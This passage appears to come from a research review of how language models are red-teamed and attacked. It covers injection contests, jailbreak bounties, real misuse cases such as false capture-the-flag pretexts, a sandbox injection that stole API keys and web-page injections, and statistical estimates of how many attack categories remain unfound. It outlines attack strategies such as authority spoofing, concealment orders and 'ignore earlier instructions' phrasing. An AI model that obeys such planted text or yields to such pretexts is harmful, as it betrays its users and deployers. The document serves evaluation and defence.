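To test whether attacks transfer between models, the team took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on every model that could process them. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare.

| Model that the attacks first beat | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
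|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 276 | About 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

An evaluator who tested Opus only with attacks that had beaten Qwen would have given it an almost perfect score. Attacks that beat the most robust model are much more useful as stored tests, but the contest produced only 44 of them for this set.

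Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ mainly in strength, so one that beats the best-defended model also beats the rest. Either way, the models share weaknesses, because attacks on Opus would not transfer so well if each model failed for different reasons.

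The team acknowledges, however, that the transfer rates may be too high. Contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, so some of the attacks on Opus may already have worked on weaker models. The team also ran each attack only once per model, although many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on.

### How many mechanisms lie behind the successes

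The team used language models to write more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in the submissions. A program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and another model reduced the clusters to a short list. After checking the list by hand, the team settled on 27 strategies and labelled every attempt, assigning an average of four strategies to each.

The attempts relied heavily on a few strategies. About 51% offered a legitimate-sounding reason for the harmful action, 44% told the agent to hide what it was doing, and 41% impersonated the user or someone in authority. Only 0.6% used another language or switched between languages, and 0.4% made an emotional appeal.

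The success rates are weak evidence of which strategies work best. For 24 of the 27 strategies, the rate was between 3.0% and 4.3%, with fake reasoning at the top. A typical attempt combined four strategies, so each strategy's rate partly reflects the others used with it. Emotional appeals succeeded in 1.6% of attempts, but that rate is based on only about 18 successes, and someone who worked seriously on them might have done better.

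The team also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five.

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Decorated list of high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
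| Fake ethical settings that govern how rules apply | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The first template worked in about half of the contest's 41 scenarios, and one person wrote all 63 versions. The first four templates also look like variations on one idea, which is to present the attacker's text as having more authority than the agent's real instructions. An evaluator who grouped attacks by the defence that would stop them might count these four as one category.

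The 8,648 successes therefore probably represent a few dozen mechanisms at most. The number could be well below 27 because several strategies overlap. For example, fake system prompts, fake delimiters, fake conversation turns and forged tool outputs would all fit PIAtlas's structural spoofing class. But the five templates account for only 117 attacks, at most about 4% of the successes the team searched. Reducing 1,000 clusters to 27 strategies could also have merged a rare new mechanism into a familiar one. The contest is good evidence that familiar mechanisms still work, but much weaker evidence of how many others exist.

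### The 2025 agent contest and Gandalf

Two earlier collections of attacks are as large or larger, but their organisers sorted them less fully.

| | Gandalf | 2025 agent contest | 2026 injection contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15,448 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 279,675 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attacker's goal | A password | 44 scenarios in four harm categories | 41 scenarios |
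| Sorting of attacks | Nine overlapping categories | Clusters of similar attacks, with three common strategies described | 27 overlapping strategies |
| Published frequency of each category | No | No | Yes |

In the 2025 contest, participants attacked 22 models over a month and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports a higher headline rate of 12.7% because it counts successful sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks through the chat window in 5.7%.

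The organisers converted the successful attacks into embeddings and looked for clusters. Most attacks were specific to one scenario and model, but some templates worked across many. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B after contestants changed little more than the harmful request. As in 2026, attacks that had succeeded against robust models were the most likely to transfer.

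The three common strategies were replacing the system's instructions, imitating the model's own reasoning, and pretending that a new session had begun. The first two are also on the 2026 list. Imitating the model's reasoning appears to be the same technique as Fake Chain-of-Thought, which OpenAI called a novel class when its automated attacker GPT-Red found it. If so, contestants were already using the technique in spring 2025, and it was new only to OpenAI's own catalogue.

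Gandalf is an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses five weeks of play from autumn 2024, when the game randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of defences. Players must enter the correct password to advance, so the game records success without a judge.

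The nine categories include persuasion, disguised input, fiction, and requests for partial information such as a rhyme. The team labelled 100 to 200 prompts by hand for each category and trained a classifier to label the rest. Several categories were too rare to find efficiently by random sampling. Players also submitted many slight variations of the same attack and averaged nearly eight prompts per session.

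Pfister and colleagues found that the most effective attack category depends on the task. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about 20% of the time in open-ended chat but about 50% when the model was summarising the player's text, after adjustment for differences in models and defences. A chatbot already treats the player's text as instructions, but an attacker has to get a summariser to do so first.

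The attacks were at least varied enough to get past different defences. When the team replayed a selection of them against three defences, only 14.5% failed against all three. But a password is an unusual target because a hint, such as a rhyme, can reveal it. A hint about the meeting notes would be of little use to someone who wanted the office assistant to forward them. Pfister and colleagues accept that their results may not extend far beyond password extraction.

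### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. For language models, the largest rewards usually go to universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer every forbidden question on a list. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from tests of filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first two rows below come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the third from *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

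| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, ten questions | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, eight questions | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four entrants answered every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Red teaming of the next generation | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

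Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 or 1,700 hours isn't enough to show that either system was harder to break than the one in the demonstration. If people found universal jailbreaks at random, at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time and none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. Anthropic has better evidence for the newer design. In human red teaming, a filter that reads the question and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half.

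The most successful strategies in the demonstration were ciphers, role play, replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. All four were known categories, so the winners probably succeeded by adapting them. In later tests, Anthropic identified two broad classes of attack that still beat the first generation of filters. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model reassembles, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. Naming these classes probably helped other evaluators more than the count of successes did, because they could test their own systems against each class.

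Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It now has a continuing programme that also invites reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*).

OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties include the terms but no results. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the second prize, leaving only discretionary awards for partial success. In July 2026, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't tell which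 categories they tried.

A model can resist universal jailbreaks and still fail against narrower ones. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme, keeps a store of known jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The drop across the three models suggests progress against known attacks.

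Organisers and attackers can also disagree about what counts as a success. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. A bounty with fixed questions and published criteria avoids some of these disputes, but it misses any harm the questions don't cover.

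### Prizes, copying and fixed scenarios

Contestants work on whatever earns money. The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* argues that having several leaderboards encouraged diverse strategies. The leaderboards probably attracted people with different skills, but none of the prizes paid specifically for a new mechanism. A contestant with a working template could earn more by trying it on the next scenario than by spending a week on an idea that might fail. A prize for the first success with each mechanism would change that, although the judges would need a catalogue of known mechanisms and a rule for deciding what was new.

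The rules also influence the attacks. In 2026, an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as successful, which helps explain why 44% of attempts told the agent to conceal its actions. Real attackers who need only one quick theft might not try to hide it.

Copying is harder to correct for. The 2026 organisers removed exact duplicates, but changing one character made an attack count as new. They say they don't know how best to handle people who submit many versions of one strategy. In 2025, they warned that OpenAI's o3 might look weaker than it was because it was added late, presumably when contestants already had working attacks to try on it.

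The most active 50 people in the 2026 contest, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts and successes. If only those 50 searched seriously, the chance that at least one would think of a mechanism known to one person in a hundred falls from 99% to about 39%. Repeated attempts by the same person also add less information than attempts by different people. A standard approximation is

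effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (average attempts per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation here measures how similar the outcomes of one person's attempts are. Each person made about 585 attempts on average. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 271,588 attempts would be equivalent to about 9,000 independent ones, and to fewer still because some people made more attempts than others. Dziemian and colleagues reply that about 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. These findings support the ranking of the models, but they don't show that the attackers had different ideas.

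Private bounties may reduce copying, since participants can't publish what works, but they keep outsiders from examining the attacks. In 2026, Gray Swan compromised by giving each developer the attacks on its own models, giving the full data to the British and American government institutes, and publishing only 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model.

The scenarios also fix the harm categories in advance. If a contestant had made the email assistant delete the inbox instead of marking the deadline notice as read, the program checking for the specified action would have recorded a failure. The mix of scenarios can also be uneven. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a spring 2026 contest between automated attackers and defenders in which 17 of the 21 final scenarios concerned indirect injection or data leaks, and only one concerned the supply chain. The organisers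 kept these scenarios separate from the ten used for development, which makes it harder for entrants to tune their programs to the test but doesn't widen the range of harms.

Failed attacks receive less attention than successful ones. The 2025 cluster analysis and the 2026 transfer tests used only successes, so neither would include a promising mechanism that narrowly failed everywhere. The 2026 strategy labels, however, cover every attempt. They show, for example, that contestants hardly tried other languages. A reader who saw only the successes could have concluded that such attacks don't work.

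Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest regularly with new scenarios and models. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a $300,000 indirect injection contest, its largest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI sponsored it, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Adding scenarios during a contest limits how long people can succeed with one template, unless it works in almost every scenario.

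Attracting a varied crowd may be getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

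## What attackers do to deployed systems

Contest rules fix the target and the goal, but criminals, spies and website owners set their own goals. Whether a test covers real attacks therefore depends on what these people do. Evidence about that is much patchier than evidence from contests, because nobody sees all their attempts and the organisations that see some of them publish only a selection.

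### How an attack enters the record

| Record | How a case enters | What seldom or never enters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | The developer notices suspicious accounts, investigates them and decides to publish | Misuse that looks like ordinary work, or that runs on a downloaded model |
| Collections of jailbreaks | People post prompts on forums or share their chat logs | Techniques that their inventors keep private |
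| Searches of the web | A page contains a phrase on the searcher's list | Unlisted wording, and anything in emails or private documents |
| Incident databases | A journalist, victim or company describes the event in public | Events that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Vulnerability databases | Somebody reports a flaw in a product | Often, whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack |

Threat reports give the most detail. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so they can prove that a kind of misuse happened but not how often it happens. The case studies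 in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations, so their titles name the harms rather than the methods used to get the model to cooperate.

The largest count also doesn't record how people got past the model's refusals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. It matches 13,873 observations to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. The classification provides a lot of information about harm categories, but almost none about attack categories in the sense that matters to a red team.

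A fixed catalogue can miss new behaviour. Every observation fitted ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found that it had no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous accounts apart. One espionage group, whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group was unusual because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, which a count of techniques could not show.

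Incident collections depend on what people chose to write about. In an early example, Google DeepMind (2024) and its partners gathered nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and sorted them by tactic. Journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than about a chatbot that helped someone write malware.

In 2023, Piet and colleagues observed that the jailbreaks circulating among users changed slowly. This suggests that users often reused jailbreaks and adapted them gradually, at least among those who had no particular filter to beat.

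### Pretexts and false identities

Google's reports give the best view of how attackers prompt a model, because they describe some of the prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 Google described a group that tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts on its chatbot, Gemini, to obtain malicious code. These prompts were known attacks in the strict sense, since the group copied them from others. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that state-linked hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini without finding novel techniques.

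By the end of that year, some attackers were lying about their purpose to get past refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition on practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system. The attacker began many later requests about phishing and break-ins with the same claim. An Iranian state-sponsored group responded to refusals by claiming to be a student finishing a university project or the author of a paper on cybersecurity.

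In May 2026 the method was much the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers, and calls this a simple form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis's definitions would make it a jailbreak by scenario framing or social engineering, which both appear in every large catalogue.

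In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic responded to Claude's objections with simple rewording. The operator asked Claude to help score staff articles for political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

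A red team can easily try all of these pretexts, but deciding whether they worked is harder. Google points out that the capture-the-flag questions would have been harmless if a real competitor had asked them, so a judge who reads only the conversation can't tell whether the model was deceived or helped a legitimate user. Most jailbreak tests avoid this difficulty by using plainly forbidden requests, so they test the pretext without the ambiguous requests that made it effective.

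### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Much misuse never triggers a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. In 2025 a Russian government-backed group used malware that queried an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for commands to collect information about a computer and copy its documents. An administrator might request the same commands when moving files to a new machine. The group did not have to defeat a safeguard, so a test of jailbreak resistance would have missed the problem no matter how many attack categories it included.

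Some attackers spread the work over several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Each company then sees one step, which may look harmless. Defenders in general also see only part of a campaign. Anthropic could see how a Russian espionage group used Claude to build and repair its tools, while Microsoft reported in July 2026 how malware reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi in the same campaign.

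Other attackers steal access. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using stolen API keys, the strings that let a program use a model on somebody's account. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Banning the attacker's own account doesn't stop this, though developers cite such bans as one reason attackers can't make unlimited attempts.

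### Instructions planted on web pages

Web pages are the only place where outsiders can count real injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They added matches from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Most of the work was removing tutorials, news articles and source code that only discuss injections. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were instructions meant for an AI system.

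Injections appear on a small share of web pages. In Common Crawl, the best sample for measuring that share, the team found them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They were also repetitive. The team grouped all 15,387 injections into 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once.

The next table gives the apparent aims. A host is roughly a website, and many injections had more than one aim.

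| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Few of the people who put injections on web pages are attackers in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl sample, about 81% of the injections came from the site's operator. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who tells a scraping program to return random numbers may just be trying to protect the site's content. Only about one injection in 1,200 was meant to steal data, compared with 32 of the 62 attacker goals in InjecAgent. A benchmark that weighted attacks by how often they appear on the web would consist mostly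 of nuisance and protest.

The team also found that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, and that 43% added jailbreak-style language. The first figure is close to circular, because the team searched the web largely for phrases that replace a task. That search would normally have missed encoded instructions and email-style requests that merely sounded reasonable. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, about half of the attempts offered a legitimate-sounding reason for the harmful action. The web search therefore shows that people use the crude method and copy it from one another, but it can't show that real attackers avoid subtler methods.

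To test whether the planted text works, the team ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages in four formats. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and stayed between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Nobody had adapted these stored attacks to the target, so the low rates are consistent with the experiments on known attacks. They don't show how well an adapted injection would work on the same page.

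Google also searched Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches, and then had human reviewers check them. It found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, polite guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, so real attackers, at least on public pages, lagged behind published research.

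Google's malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, and with so few cases, a handful of copied pages could account for much of the rise. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares these results with a parallel search by the security company Forcepoint, which also found both harmless and malicious injections. This agreement offers limited reassurance because searches that start from similar phrases miss the same kinds of injection. Both would also miss the malicious emails in the office assistant case. A thief targeting a particular victim has little reason to put the attack on a public page, where an archive will keep a copy.

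### Attacks on AI tools and the software around them

The clearest examples of sophisticated attacks involve systems built around a model. One Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. It then planted instructions in the sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. A sandbox is a closed environment for running untrusted material, but this one held the vendor's API keys for several providers, and the group used the injected instructions to extract them. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using the same method with slight changes for each target. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

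This was an indirect prompt injection that stole something valuable from a working product, and the web searches had found almost no examples of that. The follow-up campaign used what testers would call adapted attacks. Anthropic has not published the injected text, so outsiders can't tell whether the mechanism was new. Anthropic also saw several other attackers use prompt injection to take keys from services built on LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to different models.

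In other cases, attackers did not need to fool a model. Google describes malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent that contained hidden code, and a criminal group known as TeamPCP or UNC6780 that slipped a password-stealing program into LiteLLM in March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that attackers have made no breakthrough against the core security of frontier models and target the surrounding software instead. The claim that they target surrounding software is well supported. The lack of a breakthrough is harder to accept as a sign that the models are strong, because contestants in Gray Swan's contest injected instructions into all 13 models, including Google's, and attackers may just find it easier to steal a key.

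CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* reports Google's finding that the same group, UNC6780, later put forbidden weapons-related material in its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to inspect the file. By November 2025, Google had already recorded earlier malware that carried written instructions meant to get it past AI analysis. Because the newer attack aims to cause a refusal rather than prevent one, a jailbreak test would record the scanner's response as a success for the defender.

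An evaluator who has catalogued only ways of obtaining forbidden help would count this as a new category. It would probably belong under service disruption in Iyer and colleagues' grid, the row in which they found no benchmarks.

The claim that real attackers rely on simple or public methods fits the text they send to chatbots fairly well. It fits attacks on automated systems with something worth stealing less well. Anthropic writes that no operation in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, but it is referring to hacking methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, so the remark isn't evidence about ways of attacking models.

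### Recorded incidents beside tested categories

The table compares six of these cases with the public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited. It is only an illustration, because six cases picked for their variety can't be used to estimate a coverage rate.

| Incident | Attack category | Do the audited benchmarks test it? |
|---|---|---|
| False competitor or student asks Gemini for help with hacking | Scenario framing, false identity | Yes (HarmBench), but with plainly forbidden requests |
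| Hidden text on a web page demands random output | Plain command in outside data | In part: the delivery, but hardly the aim |
| Injection into an evaluation sandbox steals keys | Indirect injection, wording unpublished | Yes by category (InjecAgent, AgentDojo), though AgentDojo has no such setting |
| Malware carries material that makes a scanner refuse | Triggering a refusal | No |
| Malicious add-on for an agent runs hidden code | Compromised software | No |
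| Hacktivist works through stolen API keys | Stolen access | No |

The system cards of November 2026 would probably cover the same three cases as the benchmarks, with the first under jailbreak robustness and the other two under prompt injection. Readers can't tell from these labels whether any test involved a sandbox full of keys. Developers may well examine stolen keys and compromised software elsewhere, as ordinary security problems, but a reader who judges a model's safety in use by its attack success rate would not see that work.

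An evaluator would need a threat model of the whole deployed system to find the three missing cases. They have little in common with the gaps that a more detailed catalogue of jailbreaks would fill, so adding fifty more persuasion techniques to HarmBench would not cover any of them.

Red teams also use attack methods that don't appear to have produced any of the published prompts from real attackers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, for example, describes automated attackers that add random tokens to an injection and keep those that raise its chance of success, or that search through many rewritten versions. These methods are still worth testing with, because the published record over-represents careless attackers and is a poor guide to what a careful one would do.

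### Failures found after release

Attacks that outsiders found after a model was deployed provide a more direct check on red teaming. The strongest evidence comes from a developer's admission or a recognised evaluator's test.

| System | Evidence | Novelty of the attack | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's account of the capture-the-flag pretext | Adapted, after one refusal | Google doesn't say how long after release |
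| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Test by FAR.AI | Known: a public jailbreak for the previous model | About 15 minutes of work |
| Claude Fable 5 | Test by 0DIN with its stored jailbreaks | Known: at least 11 worked | Before Anthropic suspended access |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | Targeted attack by Johann Rehberger, small sample | Adapted, and possibly a new category | Under four months after it became the default |

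The Gemini case is the most informative, though the least technical. Google had presumably tested for false identities, which are among the oldest jailbreaks, but the attacker got through by changing the story after a refusal, without penalty. Google then strengthened the model and its filters against such requests. The Auto Mode case is weaker evidence because it rests on one researcher's small sample, but it is the only one of the four in which the testers' list may have lacked the attack mechanism.

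Known attacks probably appear so often here because people try them first. 0DIN can run all its stored attacks against a model soon after release, whereas a new mechanism takes longer to find and its inventor may keep it secret.

Four cases can't show how long a red-teamed model usually lasts before someone breaks it. Estimating that would require a list of all releases, including those nobody broke, with the date of each model's first confirmed failure, if any. Developers could supply much of this data by adding the model version and its release date to the cases in their threat reports.

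### Who gets caught

All these records overrepresent careless attackers. The Iranian group that posed as students pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the whole campaign. One criminal in Anthropic's report exposed a server's address and the access tokens for several messaging bots. More careful groups also get caught, including the Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to a well-known state hacking group. But an attacker who makes no mistakes and whose requests look like a student's may never be investigated.

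A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If *n* is the number of attackers of each kind and *d* is the chance of catching one, then

simple attackers' share of those caught = (*n*₁ × *d*₁) / (*n*₁ × *d*₁ + *n*₂ × *d*₂)

where 1 stands for simple methods and 2 for sophisticated ones. Suppose 80 attackers use simple methods and 20 use sophisticated ones, and a developer catches half of the first group but only 5% of the second. It will catch 40 simple attackers and one sophisticated attacker. Simple methods then make up 98% of the cases in its files, although only 80% of attackers use them.

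Publication can have the opposite effect. If the developer describes every sophisticated case and one in ten of the simple ones, readers will see four simple cases and one sophisticated case. The 80% share of simple cases matches the true share only because of the numbers chosen here. With different detection rates, the same five case studies could come from a population in which sophisticated attackers were rare or in the majority.

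Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score grew from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Developers also cannot monitor an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. They have no account to ban and no log to study, so the attack is recorded only if a victim or an investigator later finds the results.

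## Estimating how many attack categories remain unfound

Red-team results don't include the attack categories nobody found, and developers' files have the same gap for attackers who were never caught. Ecologists have a similar problem, because every collecting trip misses some rare species. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a second trip. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes Corbet's question from two others: how many species exist in total, and how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species.

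Ecologists estimate how many species a sample has missed by looking at the rarest species in it. If many species turned up only once, more sampling will probably find others, but if nearly every species turned up many times, few are probably missing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find faults. Each input is a specimen, and each path it takes through the code is a species. In red teaming, a successful attack would be the specimen and its attack category the species.

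### Three estimates from the same attacks

Suppose testers collect 1,000 successful attacks on the office assistant. These fall into 40 categories, of which 12 occur once and six occur twice. The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his assistant I.J. Good, gives the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen category:

categories seen once / successful attacks = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

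This works because an attack picked at random from the 1,000 has a 1.2% chance of being the only example of its category, in which case the other 999 attacks would have missed that category. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the formula is exactly right on average for a sample with one attack fewer, so its bias in a sample of 1,000 is tiny.

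Chao's formula estimates the total number of categories:

categories found + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

The added term estimates how many categories the testers have never seen. It would be about right if all categories were equally common. When some are rarer than others, more go unseen, so there are at least 52 categories in total and the testers have found at most 77% of them.

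A third formula in *STADS* predicts what more testing would find. With 12 categories unseen, another 1,000 successes should reveal

12 × [1 − (1 − 12 / (1,000 × 12 + 12))¹⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 7.6 new categories

The testers could therefore correctly report that they have covered about 99% of successes or at most 77% of categories. The missing categories are rare in this sample but could still be harmful. The 1.2% is the chance that the next success, not the next attempt, reveals a new category. If 3% of attempts succeed, the chance per attempt is only about 0.04%.

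Estimates from so few rare categories are imprecise. If three categories, rather than six, had occurred twice, Chao's formula would give 64, and if twelve had, it would give 46. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a worst-case error bound for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 attacks and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points, so the true chance that the next attack belongs to an unfound category could be as high as 17%. A standard approximation gives a narrower range of roughly 0.2% to 2.2%.

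Estimates of how much remains unfound can be wrong even when the sample is very large. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and calculated after 12 hours that it had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours and 125 million inputs, the estimate was 97.9%, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the second total was too low, and the first was probably too high.

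### Comparing two teams

Evaluators can also estimate the total from the overlap between two teams' lists, without counting how often each category occurs. Suppose one team finds 30 categories, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all categories, the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 categories, so four of the estimated 40 remain unfound. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of animal populations by marking animals, releasing them and trapping again. Chapman's version, which suits small samples better, gives an estimated total of 39.8.

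Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so comparing two red teams probably won't produce a reliable one.

The calculation also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a category the first team found than one it missed. Teams with similar training break this assumption. Suppose 108 categories exist, and 17 are so well known that both teams always find them. Of the other 91, the first team finds 13 and the second finds seven. If they find these independently, they should have one in common. Their lists would then contain 30 and 24 categories with 18 in common, as before. The formula would still give 40, although the teams had found only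 a third of the categories.

The estimate will also be too high if the organiser asks one team to concentrate on jailbreaks and the other on injections, because their lists will overlap less.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions that allow some bugs to be easier to find than others, some testers to be better at finding them, or both. With enough teams, such a model could partly correct for the 17 famous categories. But it could not reveal a category that nobody with the teams' shared background would think of.

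### Copying and learning

Good-Turing and Chao's formula treat every attack as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but red teamers' attacks rarely fit that assumption. In Gray Swan's 2026 injection contest, one contestant wrote all 63 successful versions of a template with a fake control panel. The template is common if we count attacks but occurs only once if we count contestants, which suggests that there might be equally good ideas that nobody tried.

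Eriksson makes a similar point about butterflies. Members of a species cluster together, so each day's catch can more plausibly be treated as independent than each specimen can. In red teaming, the closest equivalent of a day's catch is everything one person finds. Suppose the 1,000 attacks came from 50 people, and that 20 categories were each found by only one person and another ten by exactly two. The next person should then add 20/50, or 0.4, new categories on average, and Chao's formula gives a total of about 60 instead of 52. Counting by person doesn't help if people copied one another, because a copied category looks like an independent discovery.

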